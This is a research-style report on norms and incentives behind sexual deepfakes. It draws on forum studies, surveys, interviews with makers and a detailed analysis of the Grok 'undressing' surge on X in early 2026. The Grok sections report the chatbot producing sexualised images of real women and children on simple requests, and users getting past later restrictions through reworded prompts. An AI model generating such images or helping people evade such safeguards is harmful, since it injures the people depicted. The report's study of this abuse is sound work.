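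Providers' influence on the content of requests is easier to see because they put their conditions in writing. Six of the ten most prolific providers opened threads that set conditions. One would accept only Asian targets, and another preferred "pretty, young, women". Some wanted to know who the target was. One asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester, then wrote, "[T]he more info the more likely i am to choose her".

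That last condition adds to the harm because it gives a man who might have posted an unnamed photograph a reason to identify a woman he knows to strangers, some of whom may go looking for her. He would also find it hard to explain what he had done if it came out.

### The excuses members give

In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza published *Techniques of Neutralization*, a theory of how young people come to break the law. They thought most delinquents accepted the ordinary rules and learned excuses that let them break those rules without feeling like bad people. This differed from a common view at the time, that delinquent groups had their own morality in which crime was admirable. Sykes and Matza described five kinds of excuse.

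All five have rough counterparts in deepfake forums. The examples in the table come from Timmerman and colleagues' study of 148 discussion threads on MrDeepFakes, Han and colleagues' study of requests on the same site, and Oehmig's study of 4chan posts.

| Technique | The excuse | Closest example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | I had no real choice | "I make porn because thats what people want" | Timmerman and colleagues |
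| Denial of injury | Nobody got hurt | A fake video isn't violence, and people have pasted faces onto bodies for decades | Timmerman and colleagues |
| Denial of the victim | She had it coming | Women who post pictures of themselves have consented, or want attention | Oehmig |
| Condemnation of the condemners | My critics are the problem | Journalists cover deepfakes unfairly | Timmerman and colleagues |
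| Appeal to higher loyalties | I did it for my group | The video would fill a gap in the community's collection | Han and colleagues |

Two of these fit poorly. The member who makes porn because people want it points to demand but doesn't claim that anyone forced him, and the complaints about journalists seem to come mostly from fear that bad publicity will get the site shut down. Denial of injury and denial of the victim fit much better. One MrDeepFakes member said they would be thrilled if somebody found them attractive enough to deepfake, which treats the lack of consent as unimportant.

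The arguments on MrDeepFakes look like those of people who know the ordinary rule and want an exemption from it. A vocal group of members said that making pornography of people without their consent was wrong. Everyone who discussed using deepfakes for fraud opposed it, though some worried mainly that it might bring legal restrictions. People who disapprove of a practice but stay in a community built around it resemble the citizens of Bicchieri's imaginary society, who condemn bribery but may pay bribes anyway.

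Loyalty to the group may help keep members there. When members asked about a possible federal ban in the United States, a staff member replied that it would let them do something else "without feeling bad about quitting", which suggests that quitting, rather than taking part, would have felt shameful.

Some of the 4chan posts don't fit Sykes and Matza's theory at all. They describe women's bodies as naturally at men's disposal. A few celebrate the technology because it takes away women's control over their own image, and in some the stated aim is to distress the target. One poster requested fake nudes of a woman and her daughter to get back at the woman's husband. Someone who wants the target to suffer isn't denying the injury. These posts are closer to the view Sykes and Matza argued against, in which a group has its own standards and its members follow them.

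Explaining how badly these images hurt people might change the mind of someone who has told himself that they don't, but it would confirm to someone who wants to cause distress that the images work. Oehmig doesn't count how many posts express each attitude. The two studies also don't establish that 4chan users are crueller than MrDeepFakes users, because Oehmig searched for posts about making abusive images, whereas Timmerman and colleagues read a discussion section, where people go to debate topics such as ethics.

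In Sykes and Matza's theory, the excuse comes before the act and makes it possible. But forum posts rarely show which came first, and Marwick noted that harassers often seem to find their reasons afterwards. An excuse invented later can still do harm if it convinces a reader who hasn't yet made a deepfake.

### Do a community's rules change whom it targets?

MrDeepFakes' rules allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, defined as people with more than 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on sites such as Instagram and YouTube. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 of them (14%) fell far short of these thresholds, including 29 for whom they found no online presence. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had hardly any followers.

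Some paid requests also broke the rule against targeting people who weren't celebrities. In eight of the 263 requests sampled, the buyer said the target was not a celebrity. One target was a girl the buyer liked, and another was the buyer's partner. Moderators left both requests up, and verified creators replied to both. The second buyer later thanked a provider for a video made from just a few photographs. A separate ban on showing celebrities "in a negative manner" was little more effective, as a search for terms such as rape and humiliation found 1,017 videos.

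Still, the rule probably had some effect. A moderator told one user that the site screened uploads of people who weren't celebrities, and most of the 1,942 met the definition. Viewers had watched the site's videos more than 1.5 billion times at the time of the study, so keeping a private woman's video off the site spares her a huge audience, even if someone has already made it and sent it to the man who ordered it. The rule may therefore have limited public exposure more than it limited who was deepfaked.

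*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined another community, a public library where users share models and add-ons for generating images. Two of the library's rules had very different results. It banned realistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to make them. It also banned sexualised depictions of real people, but applied this rule only to pictures displayed on the site, not to what a model could produce. By the end of 2024, users had uploaded more than 34,000 models tagged "celebrity", and at least one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. Rules seem to matter when somebody enforces them. But the law is also far stricter about sexual images of children, so the library's enforcement doesn't fully explain the difference.

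*From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 55.8% of the deepfakes on 4chan's adult board, where anyone may be a target, showed people who weren't celebrities. The paper contrasts this with 4.7% "in prior studies". If both numbers were sound, they would show a very large shift from famous women to ordinary ones.

The 4.7% is doubtful because the paper gives no source for it and it doesn't match the earlier research the paper cites. The nearest equivalent in Han and colleagues' study is the 14% who fell short of the celebrity rule. That study also reports that 95.3% of the people looked up were women, so somebody may have confused the remaining 4.7% with the share who fell short of the rule. *Deepfakes on Demand* also contains a 4.7% figure, but it is the share of one model family's variants that openly advertised sexual content.

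The gap between 14% and 55.8% is large, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of people and the second a share of files. Han and colleagues also looked only at the most frequent targets, and private people are likely to appear only once. The 4chan study, however, counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, and its figure would have been even higher under MrDeepFakes' stricter definition.

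The 55.8% figure is also uncertain because the researchers used an AI system to decide who was famous, and it classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. If every error was a failure to recognise a celebrity, the true share would be nearer 44%. The researchers also treated every AI-generated sexual image as a picture of a real person, so a woman who doesn't exist would count as a private target. Requests are a better guide because they usually come with a photograph. Of 16,876 requests, 75% were for people who weren't celebrities. Some of these people may have been strangers with small followings, so the paper's claim that users target their "own social circles" goes beyond what it measured.

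The paper also argues that earlier studies overlooked private targets because pictures of them rarely leave the original thread. This is plausible, but it undercuts the idea of a shift, since ordinary women may have been common targets all along without researchers seeing the pictures. Umbach and colleagues' survey, in which current and former partners were the most frequent targets, is consistent with that.

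### One photograph is now enough

Better tools, rather than community rules, may explain who gets targeted. Experienced members of MrDeepFakes recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of a target's face, a number available online for actors and musicians but not for most other people. When the site limited deepfakes to celebrities, it was therefore mostly forbidding something its members would have struggled to do anyway. Some newer tools need only one photograph, and one of the site's community leaders later said that with newer software "you aren't limited to celeb fakes anymore".

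The 4chan data offer some support for this technological explanation. Video tools on the board typically worked from one picture, while many people making images relied on add-ons already built for a particular celebrity. Videos were slightly more likely than images to show private people (60% compared with 53%).

Better tools can't fully explain why private people are targeted, because a tool that works on any photograph also works on photographs of celebrities. One provider's rules read "IRLs only", meaning people from real life, and explicitly excluded celebrities, although the provider could have deepfaked an actress just as easily. This is a very clear case of a norm affecting who gets hurt. But providers' rules can't account for most of the 55.8% of items that showed private people. All 61 active providers together made about 21% of the items, so even if every one of those showed a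 private person, at least 63% of the deepfakes of private people came from somebody else.

In the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 6,098 comments asked for celebrities and 190 for private people. On the site's adult board a few months later, requests for private people outnumbered those for celebrities by about three to one. Much the same tools were available to both groups, so at first the difference seems to come from what each group wanted or expected rather than from the technology.

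Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text. A request for an actress usually contains her name, but a request for a classmate may contain only a photograph and the word "please", and their software couldn't identify the person in the photograph. The number of comments with a known type of target is only about a third of the 17,702 that asked for an image. If most of the other requests were for images of private people, the contrast between the two groups could shrink a great deal or even reverse.

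Technology is probably the main reason private people became easy targets, while norms partly explain whom users choose from the much larger number of people they can now target. A celebrity-only rule would also have to deter more people today than in 2018, because deepfakes of private people are now easy to make.

None of these rules seems to have made much difference to the sex of the targets. Women made up 95.3% of the people whom Han and colleagues looked up on MrDeepFakes, and 97 of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models in the library were of women. The guides that circulated in the discussion Medeiros and colleagues studied linked to add-ons for 141 female celebrities and no men. There are plenty of photographs of famous men, so a shortage can't be the reason. Contempt for women, which Oehmig found a lot of, would produce this pattern, and so would the sexual tastes of a mostly male,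 heterosexual group. We can't tell how much each contributes by counting targets.

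## What happened when Grok let people edit each other's photographs in public?

In the last days of December 2025, replies on X (formerly Twitter) began to fill with requests for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Anyone scrolling past could see these requests, whereas people have to go looking for similar ones on 4chan or MrDeepFakes. xAI also owned X, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since taken over both.

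The case is relevant to both norms and safeguards. Musk publicly joined in the trend, and two weeks later X restricted what Grok would do. In the meantime, several groups were counting the images.

### How the requests spread

The chatbot Grok has its own account on X and replies publicly when a user tags it in a post. Some users knew long before December that it would undress people in photographs. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind sexual deepfakes, cites a May 2025 article on this by the news site 404 Media. In August, xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's website. Requests to the public account such as "put her in a bikini" kept growing through December, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

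Then X made such edits much easier. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit filed against xAI in January, describes the new feature. One user posts a picture, another tags Grok and says how to change it, and the chatbot posts the altered version publicly.

Accounts differ on when the surge began. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, dates it to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates it to 31 December, when Musk shared pictures Grok had made of him in a bikini and of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

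PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) credits Musk with starting the trend. In its account, the first bikini pictures showed famous people, including Musk, who replied "Perfect" to his own. Users soon moved on to requesting pictures of people who weren't famous, and some uploaded photographs from outside X just to get a bikini version.

Users were already doing this in May, so Musk didn't start the practice, but he may have made it much more common. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many.

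The editing feature arrived in the same week, so this jump combines the effects of Musk's example and the new tool. Combining the two organisations' counts helps separate them a little. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total for 29 December to 8 January is about 4.6 million, which leaves roughly 200,000 images for the two days before Musk's posts, or 100,000 a day. By the same subtraction, Grok made about 16,000 a day in the week before that, and nearly 490,000 a day after the posts. By these estimates, output rose about sixfold before Musk shared the bikini picture and about fivefold afterwards.

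This calculation is rough, because rounding alone could cut the middle figure by nearly half and the two organisations may not have counted the same posts. Musk had also announced the feature, so he had some influence on even the first rise. Still, the surge was probably well under way before he joined in.

### Asking, making, publishing and targeting in one reply

Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that an abuser used to take to make and share a sexual deepfake: finding a tool, getting a picture of the target, making the fake in private and posting it somewhere else. Each step took some effort and gave the person a chance to reconsider. On X, the tool was part of the platform, the picture was usually already there, and the chatbot's answer was a public post. A man who would never have opened an account on a deepfake forum could make and share a deepfake with a five-word reply.

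Grok's replies also brought the fake to the target. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, an earlier AI Forensics report. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person who tagged Grok had not written the original post. The percentages include people who tagged Grok under a stranger's post to check a fact, so they aren't evidence of abuse by themselves. But they do mean that when someone asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini, the fake usually appeared directly under her own post, where her followers would see it. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January about a sexualised image of herself.

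Bouchaud also describes teenagers, most of them girls, who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as showing them as a ballerina. Under one such post, other users asked for the girl in an SS uniform, as an obese orc and in sexual images, and Grok produced all of them. These users did not have to coordinate with each other or supply a picture.

Onlookers could learn from every such exchange that people make these requests, which is a descriptive norm like the one people infer from litter on a garage floor. They could also learn that the requests work and how to word them. Newcomers to 4chan get that practical information from guides and helpful members, but on X they could read it in the previous reply. Someone who copied a request may therefore have been following a crowd, or may simply have discovered what the tool could do.

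If Grok refused these requests publicly, onlookers would still see that people ask for such pictures, but they would also see that asking gets them nothing. Counts of finished images can't show whether the trend spread more because people saw others asking or because they saw that asking worked.

### What X changed, and what kept working

Musk first responded by laughing at the pictures and praising the rise in X's user numbers, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). On 3 January, according to AI Forensics, he warned that X would treat people who made illegal material with Grok the same as people who uploaded it. The warning did not change the tool itself. Three days later X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced, without mentioning the images, that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history.

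xAI said nothing for days. An "apology" for an image of two young girls did circulate, but it came from a user who had prompted Grok to write one, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out.

On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. DW reported that X would also stop users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. By then, authorities in France, Britain and California had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

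The new limits had gaps. A week after the second change, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had also not changed Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

In later tests, nine Reuters journalists ran dozens of prompts and still got sexualised images from Grok, as Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reported in February. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) concluded that X had blocked some of the more obvious requests but that users could get round the limits with creative wording. In June, Wired magazine found that people could still make fake nudes with Grok, according to Hutchinson's *X's Grok chatbot is still generating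 fake nude images* (2026).

These tests show that a person who keeps trying can succeed. They provide little evidence of how many people try, or how many give up when the first request fails. A journalist told to find a way through will usually try harder than someone who is only mildly curious.

### How many images, and how many people?

The best-known figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. Using AI and a manual check, the researchers found that 101 appeared to show children. They then applied both proportions to the 4.6 million.

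The estimate of 3 million should be off by no more than about 30,000 due to chance alone. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so it is proportionally less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it includes any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear. Musk's own bikini picture would count. The researchers didn't see the prompts or the original photographs, and they say they can't tell how many people consented or how many pictures were already sexualised. A great many of the three million images were surely sexual deepfakes, but the figure is not a count of them.

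Conger and colleagues were more cautious. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand and counted only women. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualised images of women. They compared this with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes at its peak. The difference in scale is real, but a bikini edit requested in one sentence is very different from a video that somebody worked hard to make.

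AI Forensics took the most useful measurement because it compared Grok's images before and after X's changes. In Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. The number of such images must have fallen even further, since restricting image generation to subscribers had also cut Grok's total output. Verified users generated only 22% of images before that restriction and virtually all of them afterwards.

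However, X announced the ban on bikini edits only on 14 January, after most of the drop had occurred. AI Forensics takes the drop as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place, and X may well have switched on a filter before announcing it. Subscribers may also have asked for different things from other users. Or the fad may have been passing, since Firstpost cites an analysis by the forensics firm Peryton Intelligence that put the peak on 2 January, a week before any restriction.

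Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March. They repeatedly sampled Grok's latest public replies and analysed 50,041 conversations in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have requested and received a sexual image of a real person. One researcher checked all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

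It is tempting to conclude that abuse fell from 65% of Grok's images to 3%. The table shows why that would be a mistake.

| Source | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Photorealistic sexualised images, including swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
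| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Conversations where a user requested a sexual image of a real person and got it | 2.94–3.05% |

The 65% is based on how images looked, whatever the user had asked for, while the 3% is the share of conversations with both a sexual request and a result that matched it. If someone asked Grok to brighten a beach photograph, the result could count towards the first figure but not the second. A fair comparison would apply one definition to both periods, which is impossible without the prompts from early January. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rate had risen or fallen. Their data also leave out every conversation where Grok refused and made no image, so the 3% doesn't measure how often people made sexual requests.

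Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, although the bikini had been the typical request in January. A broader category of sexualised outfits, which includes bikinis, bunny suits, maid costumes and latex, accounted for 54.1%. The low share for swimwear is consistent with X having blocked bikinis and users having learned to ask for something else, but tastes may also have changed.

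The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone in the data who had asked for an image. Of these users, 669 appeared in only one case. The other 170 accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%. Because the study sampled conversations, it missed some of each person's activity, so the true number of repeat users is probably higher.

If X had suspended each of these users after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. This assumes that X caught every first case and that nobody came back with a new account. That's a worthwhile reduction from a simple measure, but more than half the cases would remain.

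### A spreading norm or a missing barrier?

One reading is that the trend spread because people saw others taking part and saw Musk, the platform's owner, enjoying it. He could have stopped it, so his amusement looked like permission. Many users may also have needed little persuading. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) argues that the images followed years of rampant abuse on the platform.

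The other reading is that xAI gave a huge audience a tool for undressing people without a barrier to misuse. AI Forensics stresses that simple requests worked, so users didn't have to trick the chatbot. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), the previous summer's version was harder to abuse because it was part of a standalone app, which added some friction to using real photographs.

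After the restrictions were introduced, the share of images with people in minimal attire fell by at least four-fifths within about two weeks. Users' attitudes to women can hardly have changed that much in that time, so the fall supports the case for safeguards.

But their beliefs about what they could get away with may have changed. In the same two weeks, Musk went from laughing to threatening users with consequences, governments opened investigations, and victims protested in public. By imposing the restrictions, X also signalled that it no longer approved. X therefore tightened the safeguard just as the injunctive norm was shifting, and both changes would have reduced the numbers.

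Some of the activity probably also moved to Grok's app or website, where the public counts missed it, and nobody knows how many people switched. If imitation drives the trend, the switch would still have had one benefit, because images made in private don't prompt onlookers to ask for more.

In February and March, nearly 96% of the people who asked Grok for pictures did not appear in a single confirmed case. This is also some evidence against the idea that a norm had taken over the platform. The barrier seems to have put off most casual participants and left a smaller, determined group. But none of the January studies reports how many different people asked for sexualised images, so fewer people may have taken part earlier than it appeared.

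A few prolific users can also sustain a descriptive norm on their own. Onlookers can't easily tell that nine people made a fifth of the posts, so they may well conclude that the practice is common when it isn't.

The new tool and the lack of a barrier seem to have made the surge in edited images possible, while public replies and Musk's example probably made it much larger. The fall in January seems to owe more to the restrictions than to a change in users' attitudes. X could test this with its own records. If people kept making requests at the same rate after Grok began to refuse them, the restrictions caused the fall, whereas a drop in requests before the refusals began would point to norms or boredom. Fontana's team asked X for research access to data on Grok in late 2025, and X declined.

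### The lawsuits of November 2026

Officials in the United States have mostly blamed the missing barrier. Earlier in the year, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding, among other things, that it let X users decide whether Grok may edit what they post, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. That would have given the people in the photographs a say, which none of X's January restrictions did.

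On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies, accusing them of misleading consumers. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (2026) alleges that the companies promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that Virginia is suing under its consumer protection law and wants up to $2,500 per violation.

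The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's complaint, which alleges that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a product that was lagging behind its rivals. If that is right, the safeguards were missing because people at the company wanted it that way, not because they were careless. The explanation would then involve the norms of the people who built Grok, not only those of its users.

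In a reply that Dupré quotes, X blames the users. The company calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and argues that people who tried to make it with Grok Imagine, its image generator, did so by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". X adds that it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI had already sued one user in July over sexualised images of adults and children.

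Some users worked to get around the safeguards, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a January 404 Media report on a Telegram channel devoted to doing so. On Grok's public account in late December, however, plain requests were enough. Whether X acted promptly depends on the starting point. X introduced its first restriction ten days after the surge of 29 December and its second sixteen days after the surge, but the Consumer Federation of America and other groups had asked for an investigation of Grok Imagine the previous August.

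The states have not yet proved their allegations, as Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026) notes. If the lawsuits lead the companies to hand over internal documents, those may show what xAI knew before the launch and why it let people use other people's photographs so freely.

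## If most people condemn sexual deepfakes, why do some still make them?

Most adults object to sexual deepfakes, and very few admit to having made one. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Only 1.0% said they had made a deepfake pornographic video of someone, and 1.8% said they had made, shared or threatened to share one. Even a practice this rare can hurt many people, as 2.2% of respondents said someone had done at least one of these things to them.

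Nobody knows what share of people have made sexual deepfakes, because some hide it and researchers count different things. Umbach's later survey, in Australia, Britain and the United States, put the share at 3.2%. An older survey that Flynn and colleagues cite put it at about 8%, but that survey asked about any digitally altered sexual image.

### Where condemnation weakens

Umbach and colleagues asked people to rate whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). The table shows the difference in average rating between some pairs of acts.

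| Judged more harshly | Judged less harshly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person | Watching one | 0.68 |
| Filming or photographing someone without consent | Making a deepfake of them | 0.56 |
| Paying for a deepfake | Making it oneself | 0.33 |
| Sharing a real intimate image without consent | Sharing a deepfake | 0.27 |

People judged watching deepfake pornography the most leniently, and it was also what they most often admitted to. Of all respondents, 6.2% had watched such videos of a celebrity and 2.9% of an ordinary person. The real figures are probably higher, since the researchers asked only the 28% who already knew at least a little about these videos. The leniency matters because someone who would never make a deepfake can watch one with a fairly clear conscience, and their watching helps to reward the person who made it.

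Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had made a fake video of them without their knowledge. The scenarios varied the maker (a partner or a stranger), the content (a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and the purpose (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Of the sexual scenarios, people minded least when a partner made the video for sexual pleasure, and even then 82% called it unacceptable. Only about 50 people judged each scenario, so the 82% figure could easily be off by ten points. When a partner made the video for entertainment and it showed them playing a sport, 32% objected.

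People considered sharing the videos even worse than making them, but they were much more divided about searching for them. In the typical scenario, sexual or not, only 53% found searching unacceptable. They objected more to searches for sexual videos, though still less than to making such videos. Some saw little wrong with a video that stayed private. One said, "As long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok".

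In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) apparently drew on the same 7,231 people as the later survey. They also found that people judged deepfakes for personal use less harshly than those meant for others. But their respondents thought it worse to target a partner than a celebrity. Brigham and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, were more forgiving of partners than of strangers, and Umbach and colleagues found that a target's fame made almost no difference (0.03 points).

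These results can be reconciled because the studies asked different questions. Brigham and colleagues asked people to imagine their own partner, whom many presumably trust, and the extra tolerance disappeared when the partner meant harm. Umbach and colleagues compared celebrities with "ordinary people", not with partners, and asked about crime. Someone might well think that betraying a partner is worse than making a deepfake of an actress and still want the same law for both.

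Men were more lenient than women about every deepfake act that Umbach and colleagues asked about, with gaps of 0.37 to 0.58 points. The differences in behaviour were proportionally larger. Men were 3.5 times as likely as women to have watched celebrity deepfakes, and 1.5% of men said they had made a deepfake, compared with 0.6% of women. A modest difference between two averages can go with a big difference at the extremes, and people who make deepfakes are far from typical.

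### What the makers say

Flynn and colleagues found their ten perpetrators, eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, through a recruitment company. All ten had both made and shared images. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, most of which doesn't depict real people. They recruited only from communities that ban sexual deepfakes, but three of the 28 disclosed making them anyway, and another described a friend who did. Samples this small can show what motives exist but not how common each one is.

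Several perpetrators in Flynn and colleagues' study, especially those over 35, said they were curious about what the technology could do. One described a "little God like buzz" at being able to create such a thing. No victim mentioned curiosity as a motive. Curiosity was seldom a perpetrator's only reason, and it can't explain why all ten shared what they made.

Sexual interest isn't among the four main motives that Flynn and colleagues list, which is odd for a study of sexual images. This is probably because everyone in their sample had shared images, which leaves out men who make fake nudes for themselves and tell nobody. Mink and colleagues came closer to such cases. One maker they interviewed had got bored with ordinary pornography, and another interviewee said that a friend made sexual cartoons of people he knew, perhaps including a crush who wouldn't date him.

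Revenge came up only after a break-up or a rejection. One man put sexual deepfakes of his ex-boyfriend on fake dating profiles and said "he deserved this". Another, knowing it would hurt a woman he had been involved with, sent deepfakes of her to WhatsApp groups from their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. None of the three makers in Mink and colleagues' study described wanting to harm anyone, but none talked about the harm they might have done.

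Other perpetrators wanted to impress or amuse their friends. One faked sexual pictures of male friends for stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Another's friends admired how well he had made an image, and he recalled that "No one said, 'don't send that'". Seven of the ten had also abused real intimate images, for instance by passing them around, so for them making deepfakes may have extended an existing habit.

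Flynn says in *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* that some young men encourage each other to make and share these images to bond or gain status. That may be true, but the perpetrators interviewed were 37 on average, so their accounts are weak evidence about young men in particular. They do suggest that people don't reliably grow out of making these images.

In Flynn and colleagues' study, only victims mentioned money. Four described what amounted to blackmail by people they had met online, and blackmailers are unlikely to volunteer for interviews. But one maker in Mink and colleagues' study took a paid job from a client who gave him a folder of photographs of someone's face. He used them to train an add-on and "never followed up" on what the client did with it.

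Two others in the same study turned down such work, though they had the skills and a paying customer. A client had asked one of them for sexual images of a relative, possibly the client's mother or sister. In Bicchieri's terms, their refusal looks more like a moral rule than a social norm, because it didn't seem to depend on what other creators did.

How to prevent sexual deepfakes depends on why people make them. Someone who makes them to amuse his friends would lose his main reason if the friends stopped laughing. Disapproval wouldn't deter a blackmailer, and it might not deter a man taking revenge on an ex.

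### When the community is a school

At school, the audience for a sexual deepfake is usually a class, a team or a group of friends, who may see the target every day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, schools have reported pupils using nudify apps on classmates, mostly girls.

In an American survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, reported in The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024), more than one in ten students knew of peers who had made deepfake nudes. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found that 10% of 13- to 17-year-olds personally knew a target and 6% had been targeted themselves. The figure in the headline of Thorn's press release, *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), is higher because it includes respondents aged up to 20.

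None of these figures measures how many pupils make the images. Suppose one boy in a school of 1,000 makes a fake nude of a girl whom 100 pupils know. Then 10% of the school knows a victim, though only 0.1% has made an image. A pupil who hears that "one in ten" knows a victim could easily conclude that many boys do this, and so learn the wrong descriptive norm.

The few young people who admitted to Thorn that they had made deepfake nudes said they found the tools easily, through app stores, search engines and social media. Self-reported figures like these are probably too low. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), which covers 1,003 American children aged 9 to 17, warns that stigma may hide some of what happens, so it asks some questions about people the children know. Children also needed the consent of a parent or carer to take part.

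Many pupils fear these images. The Independent's *Teenagers increasingly concerned about AI being used to create photos of them* (2026) reports that three in five young people worry about someone using AI to make inappropriate pictures of them. Quinn's *Teens Now Fear Deepfakes More Than Real Nudes* describes a British survey in which over half of teenagers thought it would be worse to have a deepfake nude made and shared than a real one. Adults in ten countries leaned the other way when they rated the two as crimes. The head of the charity behind the British survey attributes the teenagers' view to a fear that strangers could do this to them without their knowing. Someone who has never taken a nude photograph can feel safe from having a real one leaked, but could still be the subject of a fake.

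There is much less evidence on what pupils think their friends approve of. The closest evidence is a Thorn survey on real nudes, which the news outlet SAN covered in 2024. In it, 31% of teenagers said it was normal for people their age to share nudes, while 17% said they had shared their own. Teenagers seem to overestimate how common this is, but the numbers don't prove it. A pupil who correctly guessed 17% might still call that normal, and some who had shared nudes surely denied it. The question was also about what peers do, which isn't the same as what they admire.

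### How a group can approve of what most people condemn

One reason is that disapproval from a national majority has little influence over a group chat. One perpetrator in Flynn and colleagues' study belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared sexual pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend. They had taken the pictures from her account on OnlyFans, a subscription site. A couple of people objected, but the consensus was that the pictures were "fair game" because she had put them online herself.

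A group of friends who all accept sexual deepfakes is unlikely to form by chance. If 18% of people didn't object to them, only about one in 5,000 randomly chosen groups of five would contain no one who objected. So when a whole group seems to approve, either its members chose each other partly for their attitudes, or they influenced each other, or some of them disagree but keep quiet.

In an extreme form of that last possibility, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject something but wrongly believe that the others accept it. The landlords who misjudged each other's views on unmarried couples made this kind of mistake. It could easily happen with deepfakes, because when a fake nude arrives in a group chat, members can see who laughs but usually not who feels sick. The perpetrator who recalled that nobody told him not to send his image may have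 been wrong to take that silence as acceptance.

To find out, researchers would have to ask each member of a group what they think of sexual deepfakes and what they believe the others think, then compare the answers. Nobody seems to have done this. Umbach and colleagues and Brigham and colleagues asked people only for their own views, and Flynn and colleagues heard about perpetrators' friends without interviewing them. This is a serious gap because the remedy depends on the answer. If most boys in a class privately dislike the images, telling them so might be enough. Telling people this would have done little in the OnlyFans group, where some objected and the rest carried on.

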